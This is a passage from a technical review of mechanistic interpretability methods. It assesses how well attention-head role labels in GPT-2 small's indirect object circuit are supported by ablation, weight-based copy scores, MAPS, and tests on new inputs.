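- Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for attention to the token after the earlier occurrence. They were also among the 20 heads that contributed most to predicting the next token.

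If the rankings on random tokens were unrelated to the patterns on the task, two given heads would take the top two places only once in 10,296 cases, and both would reach the top three about once in 3,400. The patterns are clearly not limited to sentences about shops and drinks.

Not every published label would pass this kind of check. Other researchers described a version of the circuit in Pythia-160M, a different small language model, and labeled head 2.6 a previous token head. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* reports that on 150 examples of ordinary text, this head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

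Wang and colleagues found three weaker heads through the subject-inhibition heads' keys and called them "fuzzy" versions of the existing classes. One of these, head 0.10, is labelled a fuzzy duplicate token head but doesn't stand out on random tokens. On web text, they found that it mostly attends to the current token, and attends to an earlier occurrence when the current token is a repeated name, so "duplicate name head" would fit better. Of the two fuzzy induction heads, 5.8 gives the expected token less than 0.1 of its attention, and 5.9 also attends to words before the first "John". Wang and colleagues report all of this, but their summary of 26 heads in seven classes counts these heads alongside the clear cases.

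The random sequences test only where the duplicate token heads attend. The label also includes the claim that these heads signal a repetition by writing the position of the earlier occurrence. The team tested this by pasting in outputs from sentences in which the position had changed, and the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they did the same to the subject-inhibition heads. Changing the name but keeping its position produced less than 8% of that fall. So these early heads send position rather than identity. But the team patched the duplicate token and induction heads together, so the result doesn't show whether the two classes write different things.

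The search that found the duplicate token heads consisted of patching their link to the subject-inhibition heads, so Mechanistic Validity's case study is wrong to claim that nobody patched this link directly and that the circuit paper inferred it from the order of the layers. The real gaps, which the circuit paper lists, are that the team did not have time to check whether the duplicate token heads' query-key weights detect matching tokens or whether their output-value weights copy position.

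The induction heads' label passed tests of both attention and output on new inputs, which no other early head's label did. But the tests confirm a role that the heads don't seem to play in this circuit. An ordinary induction head at the second "John" would raise the score of "went", which doesn't help the model choose between Mary and John. This circuit instead uses the information in the head's output about where the first "John" was. Wang and colleagues noted this difference but did not work out how the heads convey that position.

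Wang and colleagues also tested the account as a whole by adding a sentence that names the recipient again, such as "Mary had a good day", just before John hands something over. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, this addition should cause errors. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. Adding a sentence about John instead left the error rate at 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition, but much weaker evidence about any one class of heads. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

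### Backup heads

The team ablated all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then ran path patching again with those heads ablated and found other heads contributing directly to the answer. They kept the eight that did not already belong to another class and had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary.

"Backup name mover" can simply mean a head that passes this search. It can also mean a head that moves names when the usual name movers are missing, which is a further claim with patchy evidence. In the intact model, four of the eight (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and writes towards "John", while 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes negatively. These are the weakest heads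 in the circuit and were selected with a low threshold, so some may have been included partly by chance.

The 5% result shows that a small ablation effect doesn't refute any head's role label. The name movers make the largest direct contributions to the answer in the intact model, yet removing them hardly changes the answer. This is possible because ablation measures how well the rest of the model performs without a head, rather than what the head does in the intact model.

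Ablating one head at a time will not reveal the backups either. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the 141 other heads in GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one, and measured how well the ranking separated the eight backups from the rest. It scored 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking the heads by how much their effect grew once the name movers were ablated scored 0.94. That score is less impressive than it seems, and the 0.60 is more useful, because Wang and colleagues had chosen the eight backups for their effect after the name movers were ablated.

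Researchers still dispute why the recovery happens. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. The word "backup" suggests heads that switch on when the name movers fail, but later heads might instead counteract the name movers' signal all the time and stop when it disappears. Both accounts predict the same recovery after a complete ablation.

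Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tried to distinguish heads that switch on from heads that always oppose the signal by changing the signal gradually. They moved the outputs of heads 9.6 and 9.9 in steps, from their normal values to their values on the same sentence with the names swapped, and measured the contribution of ten later heads at each step. If a head switches on, its contribution should stay flat and then rise, but if it always opposes the signal, its contribution should follow a straight line. Seven of the ten contributions followed straight lines, all sloping in the direction that constant opposition predicts. Head 10.7, one of the negative name movers, had the steepest slope, seven times the next largest. This fits Wang and colleagues' earlier observation that 10.7's direct effect went from negative to positive after they ablated the name movers.

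So some of the apparent backup is probably reduced opposition from a negative head. The result is less clear for the heads that carry the backup label. The experiment could test six of the original eight. Four showed the constant opposition, but 10.1 and 10.6, which are among the heads most like name movers, showed no measurable response. All ten heads responded under a different choice of reference run, so the null result for those two is uncertain. Ahmad and colleagues also left the third name mover, 10.0, free to respond, so their intervention was milder than the original ablation. They acknowledge that their intermediate steps show a smooth response but don't rule out every other smooth curve.

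### The evidence for each class

The table shows how Wang and colleagues found and named each class and what they checked afterwards. "Other inputs" means inputs outside the templates.

| Class and heads | What selected the heads | What suggested the name | Checks on other inputs | Checks with another kind of measurement | How far the circularity charge applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Direct route to the output; patching lowers the logit difference | Attention to the recipient | Contribution to the next token on random sequences, reported jointly with two other classes | Copy score from the weights; attention compared with output | Only to their direct contribution; the copying claim has separate support |
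| Negative name movers: 10.7, 11.10 | Same route; patching raises the logit difference | Same attention, opposite output | Same random sequences | Reversed copy score | To the word "negative" |
| Subject-inhibition: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Route to the name movers' queries | Name movers attend more to "John" after patching | None | Pasted outputs with position and name varied separately | To most of the name, but not to the position signal |
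| Duplicate token: 0.1, 3.0; fuzzy: 0.10 | Route to the subject-inhibition heads' values (keys for 0.10) | Attention to the earlier occurrence | Attention on random sequences; 0.10 does not stand out | Pasted outputs, jointly with induction heads | Little for attention; what this class writes has no test of its own |
| Induction: 5.5, 6.9; fuzzy: 5.8, 5.9 | Same routes (keys for the fuzzy heads) | Attention to the token after the earlier occurrence | Attention and next-token contribution on random sequences, for 5.5 and 6.9 | Next-token contribution; pasted outputs | Little for the ordinary role, which is not the role they have in the circuit |
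| Previous token: 2.2, 4.11 | Route to the induction heads' keys | Prediction from the induction mechanism, then attention | Attention on random sequences | None beyond the selecting route | Very little |
| Backup name movers: 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Direct route to the output after ablation of the name movers | The selection result itself | Same random sequences as the name movers, for most heads | Attention compared with output, with mixed results | Heavily, if the name means more than passing the search |

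The criticism is therefore fair for one class, partly fair for another, and mostly wrong for the best-known labels. The early heads have a different weakness, because most of the checks on them test where they attend rather than what they write.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The paper's best-known numbers come from three criteria for the circuit as a whole. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the full model and $C$ the circuit. The team ran $C$ by mean-ablating every head outside it.

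Faithfulness requires the gap between the model's score and the circuit's, $|F(M) - F(C)|$, to be small. The paper reports a gap of 0.46 and a model score of 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. An appendix gives a score of 2.62 for what seems to be the same circuit, which would be only 74%. Mechanistic Validity cites later work in which the figure fell below 50% under other kinds of ablation. The website also objects that the same family of methods both found and evaluated the circuit. The objection has some force, although selecting heads one at a time doesn't guarantee that they will perform well together.

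A faithful circuit can still leave out redundant parts, such as backup heads. Completeness therefore requires the circuit $C$ and the model $M$ to behave similarly when researchers remove the same heads from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small, where $F$ is the average logit difference. The gap was small when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain them.

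"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup, negative and fuzzy heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. But removing heads at random or one class at a time showed that the circuit was incomplete, which is a good argument for testing completeness as well as faithfulness.

Minimality requires every head $v$ to matter in at least one setting. For each head, the team looked for a set $K$ of other heads such that removing $v$ as well makes a difference:

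$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Every head moved the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 were barely above this threshold, each moving the score from 0.45 to 0.41.

Like the hypothesis tests by Shi and colleagues, these criteria test the list of heads rather than their labels, which the team use only to choose which heads to remove together. Passing them therefore reveals little about a head's role, as the minimality result for head 9.6 shows. Removing a head that moves the right name should lower the circuit's logit difference. With name movers 9.9 and 10.0 already removed, removing 9.6 raised it from 1.91 to 2.11, probably because of the backup and negative heads. Head 9.6 still passed because minimality uses the absolute value of the change.

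## Tests that read the role from the weights

Faithfulness, completeness and minimality don't test the labels, but researchers can test part of a label directly from a head's weights. When a head attends to a token whose residual stream is $x$, it writes $x W_V W_O$, scaled by the attention weight. These matrices are fixed after training and don't depend on the prompts, so a researcher can calculate what the head would write for any token, including tokens absent from the selection data. The matrices also contain no sampling noise, so a head can't score well just because one batch of sentences happened to suit it.

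### The copy score

Wang and colleagues used this calculation to check whether the name movers copy names. For each name, they did the following:

1. Run the model to the end of its first layer and take the residual stream at the name's position.
2. Multiply it by the head's output-value weights, which gives what the head would write if it attended only to that position.
3. Use the final layer norm and the unembedding to turn the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary.
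4. Check whether the name is among the five highest-scoring tokens.

Write $r_t$ for the first-layer state of name $t$. Ignoring the layer norm,

$$\ell(t) = r_t W_V W_O W_U, \qquad \text{copy score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} \mathbb{1}\big[\,t \in \text{top five of } \ell(t)\,\big],$$

where the sum runs over $N = 1{,}000$ samples.

A toy case shows what this adds to the selection result. Suppose the vocabulary is just Mary, John and Alice. Each name's state has a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 in the others, and the unembedding reads off the same three coordinates. The scores for an attended name are then one row of $W_V W_O$. Consider two heads, with rows for the attended name and columns for the scores of Mary, John and Alice:

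$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

With only three names, the test should require that the attended name rank first, rather than in the top five. Head A passes for all three names. Head B gives Mary the highest score whatever it attends to, so it passes only for Mary. But if both heads always attend to the recipient, they make the same average contribution to the logit difference over the six possible pairs of recipient and subject, 11/6 or about 1.83. A search for heads with a large direct contribution would therefore rank them equally, even though only head A copies names in general.

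A head with the matrix $-A$ would give each attended name the lowest score in its row, so its copy score would be zero. The test for negative name movers reverses the sign of the head's weights before calculating the score, which would give this head three out of three.

In GPT-2 small, all three name movers have copy scores above 95%, while the average head scores below 20%. On the reversed test, the negative name movers score 98% and the average head scores 12%.

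Selection made these results more likely but did not guarantee them. A head that attends mostly to the recipient and raises the recipient's score above the subject's probably has weights that favour whichever name it attends to. However, selection only required the recipient to score higher than one other name, whereas the copy score requires a name to score higher than nearly all of about 50,000 tokens. The head's original contribution could also have depended on something later layers added to the stream at "Mary", such as the name's position in the sentence, and most of that is missing from the first-layer state.

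The copy score does not distinguish between several possible labels for a head. "Copies any token it attends to" and "copies names only" both predict a high score, because the test uses only names. A head that always attends to the first name and copies it would also score high, because the calculation assumes full attention to whatever token the researcher picks. The two word orders in the templates ruled out the "first name" label.

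### Roles written as word pairs

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended this approach to 20 roles and every head in six language models. Their method, MAPS, states each role as a list of word pairs, such as (France, Paris) for "country to capital" or (Walt, Walt) for "name copying". For each head, they calculate a table covering the whole vocabulary,

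$$M = E\, W_V W_O W_U,$$

where $E$ holds the token embeddings, usually after the first MLP has processed them. The entry in row $s$ and column $t$ measures how strongly the head promotes $t$ when it attends to $s$. For a role $R$ with a set of pairs $D_R$, the head's score is

$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbb{1}\big[\,t \in \text{top } k \text{ of row } s\,\big].$$

In most of the models, $k$ is 1 for the copying roles and 10 for the others. A head counts as having a role if it passes for at least 15% of the pairs. The test for suppression uses the lowest-scoring tokens instead of the highest.

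This comes close to a role specification, because the inputs, the measurement and the pass mark are all set before anyone examines a particular head. Elhelo and Geva also ran the test on random matrices with the same mean and spread as each layer's real ones. In five models, no random matrix passed for any role. In GPT-2 xl, the largest GPT-2, 5 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads. Similar embeddings therefore can't explain most of the passes.

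The 15% threshold is lenient, though. A head could fail to copy 85% of names and still count as a name copier, a much weaker standard than "name mover" suggests.

MAPS can also separate the two copying labels, because it has one list of names and another of ordinary words. In GPT-2 xl, 71 heads pass the test for names and 35 pass for words, so at least 36 heads copy names but not ordinary words by this standard. In Llama-3.1 70B, 14 heads pass for names and 1 for words. But the label "copies names only" would be too strong for the best-known heads. According to Elhelo and Geva, each of the three name movers and two negative name movers in GPT-2 small also has many other roles.

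MAPS can also be used in the other direction, with a language model describing the pattern in a head's most prominent word pairs. Citing the same pairs as evidence for that description would be circular, even though they come from the weights.

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, had already applied a word-pair test to a single role. A successor head turns an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". The researchers listed eight kinds of series, including numbers, days, months and letters, and calculated each head's output from the weights. A head passes the test on "Monday" if it scores "Tuesday" above every other day, and it counts as a successor head if it passes on more than half of all the items. They found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters. GPT-2 Large has none,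 so the test can return a negative result.

A head that increments only numbers could pass the rule and get a label that also covers days and months, because the numbers 1 to 200 make up most of the 294 listed items. But Gould and colleagues report scores for each series separately, and they also tested the heads on Roman numerals, which were not on the original list. Heads in many models, including all the Pythia models they tested, did well on Roman numerals, but the head in the original Llama-7B did not.

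*Tracing Facts or just Copies* (2025) reads output-value weights without a list of pairs. It uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions ordered by strength, and looks up the tokens that match the strongest ones. The paper focuses on GPT-2 heads 10.7 and 11.10, the two negative name movers, but describes them as heads that support a remembered fact against a word copied from the prompt. The two descriptions are compatible, since suppressing copied words would favor the remembered fact, but they show how much the choice of task influences a label. Elhelo and Geva point out in earlier work of the same kind that this method shows which words a head deals with but not which input leads to which output, and a claim about copying needs both.

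### How many heads copy

The average copy score is "below 20%", whereas a head that ranked tokens at random would put the right name in the top five only about once in 10,000 tries. Name copying must therefore be fairly common in GPT-2 small. MAPS finds 24 name copiers among the model's 144 heads, including the three name movers and six backup name movers.

This limits how much evidence a pass provides. Suppose real name movers always pass and one in six of the other heads passes too. By Bayes' rule, a pass then multiplies the odds that a head is a name mover by six. If the three name movers had been three heads chosen at random, all three would have passed about one time in 240.

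Even that is probably too generous, because Elhelo and Geva found that most heads with identifiable roles are in the middle and upper layers, and a search for direct effects on the output also tends to find late heads. If all 24 copiers were in the last four layers, half the heads there would pass. A pass would then only double the odds, and three random heads from those layers would all pass about 12% of the time. Comparing the name movers with heads from the same layers, rather than with the average head, would have been more informative.

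The same kind of calculation gives much stronger evidence for the successor label. In Pythia-1.4B, the best head's successor score is eight times the next highest, so almost no other head in that model would pass the test by accident.

### What a late head receives

The copy score uses a name's state after one layer, but head 9.9 reads the residual stream after nine. The layers in between could change the representation of "Mary" that the head receives.

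Gould and colleagues include the first MLP in what they call the effective output-value circuit because it makes a large enough difference. To check that this MLP was not computing the next item by itself, they tried to predict that item from the MLP's output without the successor head. Fewer than 1% of the predictions were right.

Elhelo and Geva tested the later layers by running models on short prompts, such as "This is a document about England". They first forced each head to attend only to the last word, then let it attend normally. Both times, they checked which tokens the head's output promoted and compared the results with the scores from the weights. The table gives the correlations across heads for name copying and the number of heads that pass the two copying tests.

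| Model | Heads that copy names | Heads that copy ordinary words | Correlation, forced attention | Correlation, normal attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 71 | 35 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 27 | 11 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Pythia 12B | 23 | 9 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 14 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The forced-attention test is weaker than it looks because it multiplies by the same output-value weights. It differs mainly in taking the word's state from the head's own layer instead of the start of the model. A high correlation therefore shows that the early state is a good substitute for the later one, which was the assumption in doubt, but not that the head copies names in ordinary use. The drop under normal attention, which is large in three of the five models, is better evidence about that.

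Researchers can also choose how to treat the early layers after seeing the results. Elhelo and Geva skipped the first MLP for Llama-3.1 70B because doing so gave better results. They report this openly, but adjusting a measurement until it works weakens the support for the labels it produces.

Word pairs can't test labels that aren't about words. For example, duplicate token heads supposedly write the position of an earlier token for later heads to use, and no word pairs represent that. Elhelo and Geva acknowledge that MAPS misses positional information and has lower coverage in early layers. In the indirect object circuit, the most convincing weight test therefore applies to the heads at the end and not to the ones that detect the repetition.

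### What a head could do and what it does

Elhelo and Geva calculate a head's output from the weights, and by this method head 8.11 in GPT-2 small passes the test for copying names on 88% of names, although it isn't in the indirect object circuit. On prompts of the form "This is a document about" followed by a name, the head promotes that name only 23% of the time, compared with 92% when the prompt is a list in which each name appears twice. The weights don't change between prompts, but the share of the head's attention that goes to the name does. The test is therefore right that 8.11 can copy names, but whether it does so depends on the prompt.

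A test on word pairs can also miss some of what a head does, as it did for Pythia-1.4B's successor head. Gould and colleagues took 128 random passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, and measured where the head improved the model's predictions. Only 38.2% of the improvement came from succession. Some of the rest came from completing acronyms, copying earlier words and predicting items further along a series than the next one, while 28.7% fitted none of these categories.

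A list of ordered series could not have revealed the acronyms. The later items were partly visible in the weights, because the head scores items after the current one higher than items before it. The label is still useful for predicting what the head does in ordinary text. On each of 64 prompts that contained numbered lists, this head contributed more to the right answer than any other head.

To test whether models use the heads that MAPS finds, Elhelo and Geva removed the highest-scoring heads for each role. In Pythia 12B, removing the top 150 heads for name copying reduced accuracy on a name-copying task from 1.00 to 0.24, while removing random heads left it at 1.00. Removing the top 150 did not reduce accuracy on two control tasks. This is good evidence that the ranking picks out heads that matter for the task. It is weaker evidence for the label, because only 23 heads in Pythia 12B meet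 their own 15% standard for copying names, so at least 127 of the 150 heads removed do not count as name copiers.

The query-key part of a head is harder to test this way. One could calculate $r_s W_Q W_K^{\top} r_t^{\top}$ for every pair of tokens $s$ and $t$, and a duplicate token head should score highest when $s$ and $t$ are the same token. This is essentially the check that Wang and colleagues did not have time to run. But the check wouldn't work for the name movers, because their queries depend on what the subject-inhibition heads have written for that particular sentence.

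*Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) makes a more modest claim from query-key weights. If a few directions dominate the matrix, the head probably attends to relevant content anywhere in the text. Otherwise, it probably attends to recent tokens and to the "sink" tokens that absorb spare attention. This could help sort heads into broad types, but it is far from enough to show that a head's role is to find unrepeated names.

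Weights can also be used to test claims about pairs of heads. A previous token head can help an induction head only if it writes in directions that the induction head's keys read. Elhage and colleagues proposed composition scores to measure this, while *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) instead compares the subspaces the two heads use. Like the copy score, these measures show that a connection is possible, but an experiment such as path patching is needed to show that the model relies on it.

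A more basic objection is that a single head may be the wrong thing to label. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a four-layer language model into simple pieces and trained the pieces so that the model needs only a few of them for each input. Most of the attention pieces they examined spread across several heads.

One head in the second layer looked like a standard previous token head, but much of its attention to recent tokens came from a query piece and a key piece that it shared with other heads. Removing the interaction between the two pieces destroyed the attention to recent tokens in every head that had shown it strongly or moderately. The label "the previous token head" therefore describes part of a shared mechanism. The model has only 67 million parameters and the analysis concentrates on one layer, so name movers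 in GPT-2 may not work like this.

Bushnaq and colleagues also couldn't interpret these pieces from the weights alone. They needed the sign of each piece's average activation on real text to tell whether a pair of pieces usually raises or lowers attention.

### When the score came after the label

Wang and colleagues calculated the copy score after they had labeled the heads name movers, and they don't report setting a threshold in advance. They could have required the name to rank first or in the top fifty, or used a different layer's state. These choices probably matter little for the name movers, because scores above 95% against an average below 20% would pass almost any reasonable threshold, but they would matter much more for a head that scored 40%.

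MAPS later tested the label using criteria that were closer to being fixed in advance. Elhelo and Geva used their own list of names and required the attended name to rank first rather than in the top five. They also set the 15% threshold while working on six other models. The test was not blind, because they knew what the circuit paper had claimed about these heads, but they did not design its rules around GPT-2 small. All three name movers passed the test for copying, and both negative name movers passed the test for suppression.

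## Tests on inputs that played no part in finding the component

MAPS confirmed that the name movers can copy names, but the weights don't show how often a head uses an ability or on which prompts. To find out, researchers have to run the model on inputs that weren't used to select the head. These inputs can be close to the selection data, such as the same sentence with new names, or far from it, such as web pages and random tokens. The table orders them by distance from the selection data, using the example of a head labelled a name mover based on sentences about Mary and John.

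| Test inputs | Example | What the test can exclude | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh prompts from the same template | New names, places and objects | A high score that came from luck | Every rival label that fits the template |
| Changed templates | The recipient's name occurs twice | "Favours the unrepeated name" | "Copies names only" and "copies any token" |
| Other tasks | Naming the colour of an object | "Copies names only" | "Copies only words that could answer a question" |
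| Random tokens | A random sequence that occurs twice | Labels that depend on grammar or meaning | Any role that needs only repetition |
| Ordinary text | Web pages | Labels that cover a small part of what the head does | Labels that usually coincide in English |
| Other training runs | The same architecture, trained again | The idea that the role is an accident of one run | Any mistake about the original head |

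Inputs that differ more from those used to find the component don't always make a better test. Swapping the order of the two names barely changes the template, but it rules out "favours the first name". Results from unfamiliar inputs are harder to interpret, because a head that does nothing on them may only have attended to the wrong word.

### Fresh samples of the same task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured how often labels change when only the sample changes. In its copying task, the model reads five random tokens, a target token, ten distractors and the same five tokens again, and should then produce the target. The researchers drew new tokens three times and labelled every head in five Pythia models each time. The 77–87% agreement between draws comes from comparing these labels.

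That range is less reassuring than it looks because a few labels are very common. Depending on the model, 71–94% of heads are either "sink" heads, which attend mostly to the first token, or "diffuse" heads, which have no clear pattern. If labels were assigned at random in the same proportions, two draws would agree on 31–52% of heads. The real labels are more stable than that, but a rare label could be quite unstable without changing the overall agreement much.

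The labels also depend on where the thresholds are set. A head counts as a previous token head if it gives at least 0.20 of its attention to the preceding token and no other pattern comes close. The thresholds are 0.30 for sink heads and 0.15 for what the paper calls induction heads. Halving or doubling all three thresholds changes 7–35% of the labels. These changes come from the definition rather than noise, so using more prompts would not reduce that number.

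Claims about whole classes of heads can be more robust to these changes than claims about one head, because they average over many heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used its labels to show that sink heads are scarce, and previous token heads common, among the heads that all its circuits share. The scarcity of sink heads was statistically significant in all 25 combinations of model and threshold, and the excess of previous token heads was significant in 20.

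### Sentences that repeat both names

In Wang and colleagues' three-step summary of the indirect object circuit, the model discards the name that occurs twice. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests this on sentences in which both names occur twice, made by inserting "Mary was happy" before John hands over the drink. A harder version also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so her name occurs three times.

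If the model discards every repeated name, it has no name left to answer with in the first version. If it discards the most frequent name, it should answer "John" in the harder version. The table gives the average logit difference, which is positive when the model prefers "Mary".

| Prompts | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
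| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model still prefers "Mary" in both versions. Nainani and colleagues say that it does so about 89% of the time when her name occurs twice. That figure seems to be a probability calculated from a logit difference of 2.1, with Mary and John as the only options, rather than the share of prompts on which the model prefers "Mary", so it isn't directly comparable with the 23.4% error rate that Wang and colleagues found on similar sentences.

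Repeating "Mary" lowers the model's logit difference, as it did in Wang and colleagues' test. But the model still gives "Mary" the higher logit, so the three-step summary leaves something out. A summary of a circuit can be incomplete even if every label in it is accurate.

The circuit's results are odder, because it outperforms the model it is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the mean ablation of every path outside the circuit. Only the second "John" keeps a path to the answer through the duplicate token and induction heads, because no other name occurred twice in the original prompts and the search had therefore found no other path that mattered. The repeated "Mary" never reaches those heads, so the subject-inhibition heads turn attention away from "John" every time. In effect, the isolation procedure removes the difficulty the new prompts were meant to add.

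For this reason, the heads' behaviour in the full model is better evidence about their roles. There, head 8.6, one of the four subject-inhibition heads, splits its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary". Heads 3.0, 5.5 and 5.9, which detect repetition, also treat the two names about equally. In the original prompts, only the subject occurred twice, so "responds to the subject" and "responds to any repeated name" both fit. The new prompts support "any repeated name" for all four heads. This is consistent with the label "duplicate token", but "subject inhibition" looks too narrow for head 8.6, at least as a description of where it attends.

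Nainani and colleagues also report that most heads in the circuit kept their attention patterns, usually to within 0.05. This supports the labels less than it seems to, because they measured the patterns in the isolated circuit, where the new repetition had largely disappeared. In the full model, the name movers' attention changed more.

When the team searched for new circuits on the two kinds of changed prompt, they found every head of the original circuit, with 92% and 85% overlap in the connections between heads. So the same heads matter on all three kinds of prompt, but this finding doesn't show what they do.

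### One circuit, two mechanisms

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, changed their prompts in more ways and found less agreement. They varied a task's complexity (for instance, by adding a third person to the indirect object task), syntax or subject matter, then searched for a circuit on each variant and ran it on the others. For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, circuits worked in only one direction for six of seven pairs of variants and in neither direction for the other pair. Across four tasks and three models, circuits worked in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

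They counted a failure whenever a circuit's score fell short by more than the estimated noise, so some failures may be small. Many of the one-way results may also mean that a harder variant uses everything the easier one uses, plus more. That would fit Nainani and colleagues' finding that the model uses the same heads on the changed prompts, with some extra connections.

Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit with a good faithfulness score can be a mixture of circuits for different tasks. They searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using a dataset that was half arithmetic and half entity binding, in which a model has to remember which object is in which box. On a scale where 1 matches the full model, this circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuit found from arithmetic alone scored 0.92 on arithmetic but −0.17 on entity binding. The circuit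 found from entity binding alone scored 0.60 on entity binding and 0.12 on arithmetic.

The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of the other two. Of its connections, 28% occurred in both single-task circuits, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores would have no reason to suspect that it combined two others.

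Researchers usually name a head after its average behavior, which can mislead when the head behaves differently on different prompts. A head that gives the recipient 0.9 of its attention on half the prompts and 0.1 on the other half averages 0.5, which describes neither half. Checking the spread of the measurement would reveal this. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by the connections that matter for each one and then searching for a circuit in each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms, which is sensible because a clustering method will return groups whether or not the mechanisms differ.

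Different circuits don't always mean different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits for its copying task, using rare tokens for some and common tokens for others, and found that their connections differed. But the connections that appeared for only one frequency range helped on the other ranges 81–97% as much as on their own, and even repeated searches within one range returned different connections. Most of the apparent specialisation therefore came from the search. Rai and colleagues' evidence is harder to attribute to the search, because they tested whether the circuits work on each other's prompts as well as how much they overlap.

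Franco and colleagues (2026), cited in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that a name mover can carry entirely different internal signals on different templates and still perform its general role. The label "copies the name it attends to" could therefore be true on every template, even if the explanation of why the component attends to that name is true on only one.

### The same heads on other tasks

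A head that moves names on the indirect object task might do something more general. One way to check is to look for it in another task's circuit. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Merullo and colleagues (2024) did this in GPT-2 Medium with the Colored Objects task, in which the model must give the colour of an object described in the prompt. The two circuits shared about 78% of their heads.

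If one of the shared heads copies "Mary" in one task and "blue" in the other, the label "copies names only" is wrong. But the 78% measures only membership in both circuits, and a head could belong to both while copying the answer in one and finding the relevant object in the other. The paper also points out that Merullo and colleagues extracted each circuit only once and used no statistical controls, so some of the overlap, or of the difference, may be noise.

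Tasks don't all seem to use the same heads and connections, so reuse across tasks is informative. The circuits for copying random tokens scored at most 0.022 on a test of subject–verb agreement in three Pythia models, and at most 0.173 in a fourth, the smallest. The circuits for agreement scored zero on copying. Two tasks that both require the model to retrieve a word from the prompt are much more likely to share heads than two tasks chosen at random, so finding a head in both circuits is a reason to test a broad copying label first.

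### Induction heads and repeated random tokens

The label "induction head" has an unusual advantage, because researchers defined it on inputs that have no meaning. Olsson and colleagues (2022) used repeated random sequences, like those on which Wang and colleagues checked their early heads. The attention half of the definition has its own measure, the prefix-matching score. For a random sequence of $n$ tokens shown twice, one can write it as

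$$\text{prefix matching} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{\,n+i,\;i+1},$$

where $a_{n+i,\,i+1}$ is the attention from the second occurrence of token $i$ to the token after its first occurrence. A head that always follows this pattern scores 1.

Tests on random tokens can rule out explanations that tests on ordinary text can't. Suppose a page mentions Harry Potter twice, and at the second "Harry" a head attends to the earlier "Potter". The head may be continuing a repeated sequence, or it may be responding to surnames or to a familiar phrase. A repeated sequence of random tokens contains no surnames or familiar phrases, so if the head shows the same pattern there, only the repetition can explain it.

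The prefix-matching score doesn't measure whether a head copies anything, so the label also needs a test of the head's output. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 passed that test.

The score counts as independent evidence for those two heads because the search that found them used other inputs. If a researcher instead ranks all 144 heads by prefix matching and labels the top few as induction heads, the random sequences were used to select the heads, so the label needs a different test, such as one of copying or of behaviour on ordinary text.

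Researchers also use the same word for different measurements. The "induction score" in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measures attention from a token to its own earlier occurrence, which is the pattern of a duplicate token head. Only 2–6% of the heads in each model pass on this measure, while 100 of the 1,088 heads, about 9%, show the standard induction pattern. The paper explains the difference, but a reader who compared only the labels could conclude that two papers disagree about a head when the papers report different measurements.

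### Roles defined before the heads

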